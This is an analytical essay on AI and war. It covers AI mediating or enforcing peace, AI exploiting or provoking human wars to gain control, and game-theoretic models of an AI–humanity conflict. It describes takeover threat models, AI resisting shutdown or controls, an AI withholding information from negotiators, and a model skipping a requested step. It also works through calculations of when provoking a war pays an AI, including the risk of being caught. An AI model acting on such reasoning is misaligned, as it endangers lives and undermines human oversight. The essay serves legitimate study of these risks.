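They also point out that a mediator could succeed by unfair means, because a bet can look good to both sides when only one can really expect to gain. Suppose two states disagree about whether a disputed seabed contains gas. A mediator could propose that one state gets the seabed if there is gas, and the other gets a valuable port if there isn't. Both might willingly sign, even if the mediator knew that gas was almost certain. The losing state might later feel cheated and have a new reason to fight. The deal would be fairer if the mediator shared what it knew, but the state likely to lose might then reject it. An AI that cared only about avoiding a war this year would therefore have a reason to withhold the information.

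### Enforcing peace

Even with accurate information, two states may fight if one expects the other to break its word. Suppose they are evenly matched today, but in a year one will have a 70% chance of winning. The declining state can expect a settlement of about 30 by then, while fighting now is worth 40, so it may attack even though both would do better with an even split. This is a commitment problem, because the declining state can't rely on the rising state to honour the split later. An AI that could guarantee the split would remove the reason to attack. It might hold a large deposit from each government, watch for violations and pay the victim of any it found.

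To enforce a treaty between two governments, an AI would need power over both governments' money or weapons, and both would need assurance that it would use that power only as the treaty allowed. The arrangement would suit an AI with decades-long plans, because a treaty that people can't easily break makes the future more predictable. An AI that valued human choice could also accept it if both governments had agreed freely. But Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments would enable coercion as well as cooperation. For example, a government could make a threat more believable by binding itself to attack unless its neighbour gave way.

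Disarmament goes further, because it takes away the means of fighting even if the dispute continues. If governments agree to it, the AI mainly has to inspect them. If they don't, it has to seize or sabotage weapons on both sides at nearly the same time, since otherwise it would hand victory to whichever state was still armed. It would then have to watch the factories indefinitely, because people would still know how to build weapons. Disarmament would suit an AI that worried about missiles and cared little about who governed, but also one that planned to harm people later and wanted them unable to resist. People might not be able to tell which kind of AI they were dealing with.

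An AI could also try to put one power in charge of everyone. International relations scholars call the present system anarchy because no authority above states makes them keep their promises. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy. A superintelligence that escaped human control might become the ruler itself. Rule by a single power wouldn't prevent civil wars unless the ruler kept enough force everywhere to suppress them. An AI would favour such rule mainly if it also wanted the resources that came with it, as in the case where control of two countries doubled the value of the beetle project.

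The most extreme method is to remove the people who fight. The mild form of this is to replace soldiers with machines. Critch and Russell discuss the idea of settling wars through drone battles in which nobody dies. They think this would be a major improvement if it went no further, but warn that the technology is not far from allowing mass killing. Drone battles also wouldn't help an AI whose power station was in the area of the fighting.

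An AI that still depended on people's work would destroy itself by killing them. *TASRA* describes how that dependence could end in a story about a "production web". Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then trade more and more with each other, until they need nothing from anyone else. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen in pursuit of profit and growth, though nobody in the story plans to kill people. People can't agree on when or how to stop them.

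An AI with such an industry could still lose factories in a human war, so it would still have a reason to stop the fighting, but it would no longer need people. Killing them would make sense only to an AI that placed very little value on them and was confident of winning.

### The instruction to end war

People might ask an AI for peace and get something none of them wanted. Suppose several governments tell a very capable AI to minimise war deaths over the next century. An invasion that meets no resistance kills nobody, so the AI could reduce deaths by making every invaded country surrender immediately. It could also sedate anyone who seemed likely to fight, or arrange for fewer people to be born. Adding conditions helps only up to a point. A ban on killing would still allow the AI to sedate people, and a ban on any restriction of freedom would leave people free to start wars.

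An AI could also undermine peace without a badly worded order. In another fictional story by Critch and Russell, "The Corrupt Mediator", governments negotiate treaties with the help of software that learns to increase its own use. The company that makes it treats heavy use as a sign that it is working well. The software keeps settling small disputes, which pleases officials, but its agreements become so complicated that the governments come to depend on it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent.

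The crudest misreadings seem much less likely now that AI systems learn from human writing. A language model that can explain the ethics of war presumably knows that someone who asks for an end to war doesn't want everyone sedated. Thorstad's test, in which GPT-4o refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research, supports this objection. But an AI can understand a request and still not follow it. When a professor asked Claude Fable 5.2 to register its research methods publicly, it presumably understood the request but skipped that step anyway. The software in "The Corrupt Mediator" could likewise have defined peace very well, but it had learned to pursue the wrong goal.

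Better understanding also can't settle disagreements about what people want. A government that has just seized a province may think peace means an immediate ceasefire, while the families its army drove out may think peace begins when they can go home. An AI that understood both perfectly would still have to choose between them, or find someone with the authority to choose.

### Whether a well-meaning AI should impose peace

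Even an AI that cared about people, understood these disagreements and had the power to stop a war would have good reasons to hold back. Some wars end great injustices. An AI that prevented the American Civil War in 1861 and did nothing else would have left nearly four million people enslaved. It could also have freed them, but then it would have been deciding which causes were just, and its rule would have extended far beyond keeping the peace.

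The attempt could also cause the war it was meant to prevent. A government that discovered an AI interfering with its missiles might well assume that an enemy had sent it. Suppose the AI estimates a 10% chance of a war that would kill ten million people, or one million deaths on average. If trying to disarm both sides has a 20% chance of provoking the same war, the attempt would cause two million deaths on average, even if it otherwise works perfectly.

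In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, despite the danger of war, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He expected such a power to become a soulless despotism and eventually collapse into anarchy. A superintelligent ruler might avoid the collapse, but its mistakes would then be harder to undo.

One argument for an AI stopping a war without the governments' consent is that many of the people who die in wars never agreed to fight them. Respecting a government's freedom to go to war can mean ignoring what its conscripts and the children in its cities would choose. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) argued that people have reason to accept almost any ruler who saves them from a war of all against all. Most people accept a milder form of this within their own country, where the police can stop a feud without both families' permission. The argument is stronger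 for nuclear war, which could kill so many people that waiting for every government to agree might be a worse mistake than acting without their consent.

These arguments support a brief, narrow intervention much better than permanent rule. Blocking a nuclear launch could save millions of lives and still leave governments free to continue their dispute. But a mistaken or misaligned AI could also conclude that it faced an emergency, and people would have only minutes to check whether it was right. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance to a treaty that authorises an AI to block launches in specified circumstances and allows them to withdraw that authority later. Withdrawal would need a long notice period, because a government planning an attack would want to withdraw first.

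## Why an AI might use or encourage human wars

If governments authorised an AI to block missile launches, they would do so because of the danger of war. If the AI wanted more authority for its own purposes, a lasting peace could make that authority harder to get. Governments that fear each other are less likely to act together against an AI, and each may give its own AI more power in the hope of beating the other. An AI could take advantage of a war that people had already started or encourage a new one. Encouraging a war would take a stronger motive, because the AI would be causing the damage and risking discovery.

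### What an AI could gain from a divided world

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) model mathematically how division weakens one side of a conflict. They designed the model to study resistance to AI that replaces human workers, but also apply it to the Napoleonic Wars. In the model, each side divides its strength equally among its parts and fights a series of battles. Each victory moves the front one step towards the loser's last position. If an AI is a single unit with *s* times humanity's total strength, and humanity is split into *m* parts, humanity's chance of winning any one battle is 1/(1 + *sm*).

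If the AI is twice as strong as humanity, a united humanity wins the conflict a third of the time. If humanity is split in two, it wins only a fifth of the battles, and its chance of winning the whole conflict falls to 24%, even though the AI now has to get through both halves. If it is split in four, its chance is about 12%. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best arrangement against any sufficiently strong opponent, but it may not be the best against a weak one. If the AI had only a quarter of humanity's strength, a united humanity would win 80% of the time and a humanity split in two would win 86%, because the AI would have to get through both halves.

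The parts in this model never fight each other. Real wars would use up some of the strength people could have turned against an AI, but they would also leave the survivors better armed and more suspicious. Park and Tegmark's account of why people fail to unite applies more directly to war. Some people underestimate the threat, some think resistance is hopeless, and some expect to benefit if the other side wins. A government that is losing a war might well be in the last group, since it may fear its enemy much more than it fears an AI that offers to help.

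War could also loosen people's control over the AI they already use. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines this possibility in civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that don't pit great powers against each other. A government afraid of losing may deploy an AI before testing it properly. As it loses staff to the war, it may let the AI take over intelligence and administrative work, see secret data and act without approval. If the AI then misbehaves, outsiders may be unable to see what is happening in the war zone, work out whether an AI was responsible, or get in to shut it down.

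Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper. The argument assumes that the warring parties can get highly capable AI and that making it safe means giving up speed or performance. But war could make commanders more cautious, because an unpredictable system can lose a battle. The argument is strongest for a fragile state in a long war, because such a state may have few people left to do the work.

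An AI that wanted a war might not need to take part in it. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) studies how a third party can influence two leaders who each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Some leaders are always hawkish and some are always dovish, but "moderates" choose based on what they expect the other side to do. A third party that wants conflict can make it more likely with a public message if each side's aggression makes the other more aggressive, but it can't manipulate them if aggression makes the other side back down. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012) gives the example of the militants who attacked India's parliament in 2001 with the backing of Pakistan's intelligence service, whose goals differed from those of Pakistan's government. Provocation works on moderates because they are unsure of each other's intentions, so leaders who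 could check those intentions would be harder to provoke.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's militarisation argument

Turchin and Denkenberger start from an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth or have no limit in space or time. Such an AI has several kinds of rival: its makers, who can switch it off or start a second copy with different goals; states, which hold most of the world's power; and other developers, who may soon finish their own AI or may already have one. Stopping the other developers may be more urgent than disarming states, because another AI could be harder to defeat than an army. If 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random time in the same year, the second AI would arrive about eight hours after the first. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that most real teams are working on narrow systems, so the true gap would probably be longer.

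The AI acquires the means to coerce these rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger think even a benevolent AI would do this, because it would have to protect people from other AIs and might sacrifice some lives to do so. An AI with more varied aims would have to adopt military goals for a while or lose to one that already had them. It might then never disarm, because it could always imagine another enemy. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with the Soviet Union, which set out to improve workers' lives and spent a huge share of its resources on the military.

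Such an AI might work with an army because rebelling early is risky. It would have to escape its makers and improve itself at the same time, and its makers would become its first enemies. An AI that cooperates has fewer enemies, and its makers can restart it if its self-improvement stalls. Owners who want power over the outside world would give it more of this help than owners who want to solve exotic maths problems. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect military projects to take the lead, and they note that the AI could still turn on its partners after they had won together. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect the most powerful AIs to be built for states that want more international influence.

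What Turchin and Denkenberger call a "young" AI has many rivals and little time. It might provoke a nuclear war to stop new rivals from appearing, if it had its own energy supply and a safe location. An AI with more advanced technology could probably win without killing anyone. So the AI would have to be independent enough to survive a nuclear war but too weak to win in any other way, and few AIs may ever be in that position.

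The first step of the argument is also open to doubt. Turchin and Denkenberger set aside AIs that don't seek world domination because they would probably have little effect on world events. But an AI that ran a continent's power grid could have an enormous effect without seeking domination. The claim about cooperation is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on what the AI wants. Yet it applies to any AI that works well with its owners, including a company's AI with millions of paying customers. Turchin and Denkenberger observed in 2018 that the commercial sector was the most innovative. They answer that a government might take over civilian research once its military value became clear, as happened with nuclear physics in the Manhattan Project.

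### Small forces with local allies

The idea that an AI could rise to power through other people's wars has historical precedents. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) asks how a few Europeans conquered so much in the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he made his final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire during a civil war in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 European soldiers when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, and he too relied on local allies.

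Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better, and that much of their success came from skill at diplomacy. An AI takeover might similarly look more like people fighting other people who have AI advisers than like people fighting robots. The advisers could end up as the real rulers, with their human followers putting down any rebellion. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle.

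Cortés's native allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* summarises the historian Matthew Restall's view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war among native peoples. The city-state of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, had held out against the Aztecs for decades and fought the Spaniards before joining them. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that the Tlaxcaltecs misjudged what would follow because, in their experience, a victorious city taxed the cities it defeated but left their politics and religion alone. Spain, however, was starting to rule its conquests directly. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but within an exploitative colonial system. A government that used an AI against its enemy could make a similar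 mistake if it expected the AI to behave like earlier weapons, which had no plans for after the war.

Cortés exploited a conflict that had begun long before he arrived. His success is evidence that an outsider can use an existing war, but it is weaker evidence that an outsider would gain by starting one.

Disease complicates the comparison further. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay argued that smallpox did far more than technology or cunning to defeat the Aztecs and Incas. It killed the Inca emperor and his successor, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but changed his mind after reading three long histories. Afonso's victories support his later view, since neither plague nor civil war contributed to them. But Afonso's conquest was also the most modest of the three, because he had more support from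 home than Cortés or Pizarro and took ports instead of whole empires.

Luck mattered as well. Kokotajlo says that Cortés was nearly wiped out several times, and that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. An AI studying the conquistadors would have to count those expeditions too.

The comparison with Cortés is weakest on what the conqueror needs from the conquered. The siege ruined Tenochtitlan, but Spain still gained land, gold and forced labour. An AI that needed working chip factories could win a war but be left with nothing it could use if the fighting destroyed them. People also built the AI and, unlike the Aztecs with Cortés, may be able to inspect it, retrain it or cut off its power.

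Competition might still push an AI to act early. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that Cortés could have waited for European power in the Americas to grow, but another European might then have conquered the Aztecs first. Similarly, an AI that expected a stronger one to appear might strike before it was ready. It might then need human allies to have any chance, whereas an AI that could easily overpower everyone would need none. This reasoning assumes that several AIs with different aims are competing and that none suddenly leaps far ahead. It also implies that people might defeat the first AI to strike.

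### When a war pays

Whether an AI gains from a human war depends on how much the war raises its chance of taking control and how much the war destroys. Suppose an AI has resources worth 100 to it, and control over people would be worth another 50. Its chance of gaining control is 60% in peacetime and 80% if there is a war, because divided governments resist less and hand over more authority. The war then adds 20% of 50, or 10, to what the AI can expect to gain, so the AI comes out ahead only if the war destroys less than 10 of its 100 in resources.

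| Situation | Resources left | Expected worth of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 100 | 0.60 × 50 = 30 | 130 |
| War that destroys 40 | 60 | 0.80 × 50 = 40 | 100 |
| War that destroys 5 | 95 | 0.80 × 50 = 40 | 135 |

The first war is not worth it for the AI, but the second, smaller war is. Whether a given war is worth it depends on the AI. A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories might mean a loss of 40 for an AI that still relies on human industry, but only 5 for an AI with its own factories. If an AI cared about people and subtracted more than 5 for the deaths, the smaller war would not be worth it either.

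The AI would also have to keep the war small. It does better with peace if the chance of the smaller war growing into the larger one is above about 14%. Few people who have started wars could have promised to keep the risk of escalation that low. A small war also might not help the AI much, because governments hand over authority when they are frightened, and a war that does little damage may not frighten them. If the war raised the AI's chance of control only from 60% to 65%, the AI would gain 2.5 and lose 5.

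An AI that encourages a war also risks getting caught. If people who caught it would stop the war and shut the AI down, so that it lost everything, the smaller war would be worth encouraging only if the chance of getting caught was below 3.7%. Getting caught could also unite the two governments against the AI.

### Quieter means

These figures compare war with doing nothing, but a capable AI would have other options. War is easy to see, hard to predict and wasteful. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that an AI is unlikely to build its own military infrastructure because that would make it highly visible. They also accept Clausewitz's warning that war always turns out harder than expected. If the AI could raise its chance of control to 75% through persuasion or useful work, without losing anything, it would gain only another 2.5 from the smaller war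 and still lose 5.

An AI much stronger than people would gain even less from war. If it already had a 95% chance of control, a war could add at most 5 percentage points, which are again worth 2.5. A very weak AI might also gain little, because even a war would leave it with almost no chance of control. An AI between these extremes would be the most tempted, because it is strong enough to hope for control but can't count on getting it quietly. It would also be more likely than a superintelligence to misjudge a war. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a young AI short of time to prefer simple, brutal plans because they take less computation. An AI that calculates badly is therefore less likely to be deterred by the wastefulness of war.

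The fear of war may give an AI most of what it could get from a war. The fictional scenario *AI 2027* follows an American company whose safety researchers suspect that its best AI is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The AI's successor then gains more autonomy by showing officials how it could help with defence research and win the arms race. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the American president refuses because the United States is winning. The successor considers a coup but judges it too risky while people might still be able to switch it off, so it builds influence by advising officials and trading favours. With the numbers above, a rivalry that destroyed nothing and raised the AI's chance of control to 70% would be worth as much to it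 as the smaller war.

Rivalry between states can also work against a particular AI. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, which changes some of the assumptions of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI that expects its developer to shut it down allies with China's leading AI. The American government shuts down the misaligned AI despite the race with China. The president then uses emergency powers for national defence to move most of the developer's computers to a competitor whose AI seems more trustworthy. Both scenarios are fiction, so they can't show how often an emergency would help the AI that hoped to benefit from it, but they illustrate that an AI can gain from a state's fear only if that state trusts it more than the alternatives. Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors, also expects that an AI takeover would be mostly non-military.

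An AI has much less reason to avoid exploiting a war that people have already started than to avoid provoking one. The destruction will happen whatever the AI does, so it is no longer a reason against using the war, and nobody can catch the AI provoking a war it didn't provoke. The AI need only accept the authority that frightened officials offer. Governments could limit what it gains by making wartime permissions temporary. But if the permissions lapsed when the fighting stopped, the AI would have a reason to prolong the war. A fixed expiry date would remove that reason, unless officials renewed the permissions whenever the war was still going on.

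## Whether an AI and humanity would fight or strike a deal

An AI that gained authority quietly might still come to want something people refused to give up, such as a power grid or the ability to switch the AI off. Opposed goals alone aren't enough to cause a war, because fighting would destroy things that both sides want. The AI might wreck the grid it hoped to run, and people might wreck an economy they depend on. But the two sides could still fail to reach a deal, as states sometimes do, because they disagree about their chances of winning and don't trust each other's promises.

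### Why a deal usually exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon generalizes the earlier example of two states that could split a territory instead of fighting over it.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and B wins all of it otherwise. Whoever wins, A loses *a* and B loses *b* from the fighting itself. A can therefore expect *p* − *a* from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. A prefers peace if its share is more than *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than *p* + *b*. The shares between those two figures form the bargaining range, which has width *a* + *b*, so there is room for a deal as long as fighting causes some loss.

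Let A be the AI and B be humanity, with *p* = 0.4, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2. The AI can expect 0.3 from a war and humanity can expect 0.4. Any settlement that gives the AI between 0.3 and 0.6, such as an even split of 0.5 each, is better for both than war. This holds even if the AI doesn't care about people and people don't approve of its goals.

The result assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over and that neither likes to gamble. Fearon considers both assumptions reasonable for states. States can split territory, trade one issue against another, or pay each other, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. Hitler is the only leader Fearon can think of who might have chosen to stake everything on a war rather than accept a fair share.

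An AI could be another. Suppose its project is worthless unless it controls at least two-thirds of the disputed resources. People won't offer more than 0.6 of them, so the AI would rather fight. Even then, a lottery that gave the AI a 40% chance of everything would be worth 0.4 to it and 0.6 to people, which is more than either can expect from war. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But few governments would stake a power grid on a lottery, and the loser would still have to accept the result.

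### When the sides disagree about who would win

As with the two states, different estimates of *p* can eliminate the bargaining range. If the AI believes its chance of winning is 0.8, it will demand at least 0.7. If people still think its chance is 0.4, they will concede at most 0.6, so no settlement satisfies both.

If an AI and humanity each expect to win a war, at least one of them must be wrong. Fearon argues that talking may not settle which, because rivals have reasons to bluff and keep secrets. A strong AI might be able to prove its strength only by revealing the security flaw it planned to exploit, and people could then fix the flaw.

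People might even choose to risk war. Suppose they know that the AI's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.8, and think there is a 20% chance that it is 0.8. They could offer the AI slightly more than 0.7 of the disputed resources, which it would accept whether weak or strong, and keep about 0.3. Or they could offer slightly more than 0.3, which only a weak AI would accept. They would then keep about 0.7 if the AI was weak and could expect nothing from a war if it was strong, for an average of 0.56. The lower offer is better for them despite the 20% risk of war. The higher offer would be better only if they thought the chance of a strong AI was above 57%, or if they feared losing much more than the disputed resources. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, report more generally that if the sides have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee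 peace.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies Fearon's model to AI and expects unusually large disagreements about who would win. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war. States can often judge a rival by earlier wars, but AI and humanity have never fought one. Much of the fighting might take place over computer networks, and biological weapons wouldn't hurt software. Developers also can't fully predict how a model will pursue a goal, and it may behave differently outside the conditions they tested.

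These are reasons to be unsure about *p*, but two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on an estimate. Goldstein therefore adds two reasons their estimates might differ. An AI may analyse the same evidence very differently from people, and people who think an AI can never be more than an obedient tool may put their own chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to bargain about. The first reason seems weaker, because today's models learn from human writing and may reason about war in fairly familiar ways.

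Goldstein recommends better tests of abilities that matter in war, more research into how models work internally, war games that involve AI, and AI systems that analyse data much as people do. These could bring humanity's and the AI's estimates of who would win a war closer together. But accurate estimates don't guarantee peace, because people might learn from them that they would win a war today but lose one next year.

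### When one side is getting stronger

Suppose the AI and humanity divide something worth 1 in each of five periods, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. The AI's chance of winning is 0.4 in the first period and 0.9 afterwards. The losses from fighting are the same as before, and both sides know all of this.

If people fight immediately, they can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 = 2.8. If they wait, they can get at most 1 in the first period. From the second period on, the AI could expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 = 3.5 from a war, so it could insist on at least 3.5 of the remaining 4, leaving people at most 0.5. Waiting therefore gives people at most 1.5, which is less than 2.8, so they do better to attack.

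This leaves both sides worse off. The AI can expect only 0.4 × 5 − 0.1 = 1.9 from a war in the first period, so both would prefer a deal that gave it 2 over the five periods and gave people 3. But they face the same commitment problem as the two states, because the AI could demand 3.5 once it was stronger, whatever it had promised. Fearon argues that a change in power doesn't cause war by itself, since the rising side could avoid war if it could commit to making concessions later.

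The size and speed of the change both matter. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.575 or less, people could do at least as well by keeping the peace as by fighting. If it instead rose in equal steps and reached 0.9 only in the fifth period, it would be 0.525 in the second period, and the AI could insist on only 2 of the remaining 4. Peace could then give people up to 3, more than the 2.8 they can expect from fighting. A deal also remains possible in every later period, partly because little is left to fight over by the time the AI is strong. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational rivals may be able to keep the peace through a gradual shift in power.

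Goldstein doubts that the shift in power would be gradual. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems that help build better ones could speed up progress further. States have attacked to prevent smaller shifts than this, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same logic to states racing to build superintelligence.

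Some deals would change the balance of power in later negotiations. An AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in all of them, and an AI that people allowed to improve itself a little would be slightly stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise in either case and proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, including by restricting the use of AI to improve AI.

DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people can't. In the five-period example, an AI that could bind itself to take only 2 would remove people's reason to attack. But people would have to verify the commitment, which would be difficult if they didn't understand how the AI worked. They would also have to bind themselves, because the AI might worry that they would use the peace to weaken it.

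### Whether controls could provoke an AI

In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2025) criticises writers such as Bostrom and Omohundro for concentrating on an AI that carries out its assigned objective in an unexpected way. Totschnig thinks they neglect the possibility that an AI would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If an AI and humanity could each destroy the other, the result could be all-out war. Looking for ways to control an AI might then cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

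Totschnig's charge of neglect is too strong. Omohundro's chess machine resists anyone who tries to switch it off, and Bostrom counts people among the threats his pi machine might have reason to remove. But Totschnig is right that trying to control an AI can give it a reason to fight, as the five-period example shows when the roles are reversed.

Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.4 now, but people are installing controls that will reduce it to 0.05 after the first period. If the AI fights immediately, it can expect 1.9, as before. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period. People could then insist on 3.6 of the remaining 4 (0.95 × 4 − 0.2), leaving the AI 0.4. Waiting therefore gives the AI at most 1.4, so it does better to attack immediately.

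Now suppose people install the same controls when the AI's chance of winning is only 0.1. The AI can expect 0.4 from fighting, so it has no reason to attack if people leave it a modest share. This suggests that controls are most dangerous when people add them late, to an AI that already has a reasonable chance of winning. This is a reason to control AI early, and perhaps to reassure an AI that has already become powerful, but not a good argument against control in general.

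### Whether the two sides could limit a war

Even states at war usually hold back in some ways. Goldstein illustrates the choice with a game in which each side can fight a limited war or a total one. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

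Enemies often can't negotiate limits on a war, so they rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. These are obvious stopping points that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein argues that these limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. A government may spare enemy cities because it wants the enemy to spare its own. But an AI might have no cities, civilians or territory, and its data centres might be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill people.

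The lack of focal points is a good reason to expect a war with an AI to be terrible, but a weaker reason to expect one to start. In Fearon's model, the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal. If the lack of limits raised the losses from war to 0.3 for the AI and 0.4 for people, the bargaining range would widen from 0.3–0.6 to 0.1–0.8. Fear of total war could still cause one if striking first gave a large advantage, because each side might attack before the other could.

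Goldstein's most unusual remedies include giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. People could also publish price lists that match each human city with a cluster of computers, an idea borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard. They could separate military AIs from civilian ones, or give AIs physical bodies so that both sides fear the same weapons. They could also let AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, because democracies have rarely fought each other.

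Some of these remedies could make other problems worse. Giving an AI its own territory would shift power towards it, because it would be harder to switch off. Goldstein also suggests building AIs with many different designs to make it hard for them to act together, but an AI state would give them practice at doing so. And the evidence about democracies comes entirely from states run by people.

### Legal rights and trade

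Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib develop another remedy in more detail. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that giving AIs certain legal rights would make people safer, whether or not AIs are conscious. They start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and the police and government would take the company's side. The company gets the benefit of shutting the AI down, but everyone else bears most of the risk of retaliation.

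Salib and Goldstein use a game to represent whether an AI and humanity would fight or strike a deal. An attack by people can mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by the AI is anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
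| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

Humanity and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and so has nothing more to lose.

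A right not to be deleted could help under some assumptions. Suppose people still made the AI work for them but treated it well enough that it got 1,500 and they got 3,500. The AI would do better than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share with the AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so no division would work. People could also take the right away whenever it became a burden.

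Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to fight, because no court would be left if an AI broke it and won. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose ordinary contracts that courts can enforce, such as giving an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. If each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, more than the 5,000 either could gain from a surprise attack. For its contracts to be worth anything, the AI would also need the right to own property and to sue those who damaged it, as companies already can. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence. Salib and Goldstein think it probably wouldn't need the right to vote.

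The figure of 1,667 exchanges depends on both sides valuing distant exchanges as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides valued distant exchanges less, trade would generally just need more exchanges to be better than attacking. That is true only if the value of later exchanges falls slowly enough. If each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would still be better. A small chance after each exchange that the other side would attack has a similar effect.

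Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side gains by trading only if it is about 99.9% sure that the other will trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure. Contract rights would therefore promote peace much more if trade was very valuable, and they would work better if each side had already seen the other keep its contracts.

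Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence may not apply to AI, because the people in these studies could all offer each other something, while an AI might eventually need nothing that people produce.

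Salib and Goldstein reply that people could remain useful even to an AI that was better at everything. Suppose an hour of an AI's time is worth $1,000 when it designs chips and $20 when it inspects cables. The AI would gain by paying a person $15 an hour to inspect the cables and spending its own time on chips. Economists call this comparative advantage, but it shows only that trading is better than not trading. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a strong enough AI trades only while it gains more from trade than from force. The AI might also build a robot that inspected cables for less than a person needs to live on.

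### AIs too strong to bargain with

Both papers are about AIs of roughly human-level power. Salib and Goldstein set aside weaker systems, which people can turn off, and systems that could reliably overpower humanity. Goldstein writes that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less in a war as the gap in power grows.

By Fearon's formula, if an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war and would lose only 0.1% of the disputed value by fighting, it would demand at least 98.9% of that value. A deal would still be possible, but it would leave people with at most 1.1%. That might be enough to live on if the dispute was over the resources of the whole solar system, but probably not if it was over the Earth's farmland. People's fate could therefore depend much more on what a superintelligence valued than on how well they bargained.

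But an AI might pass through human-level power on the way to superintelligence, and the five-period example suggests that this could be the most dangerous time. People would still have a reasonable chance of winning and would know that they were about to lose that chance. If the AI passed through this stage faster, they would have less time to organise an attack, but also less time to negotiate.

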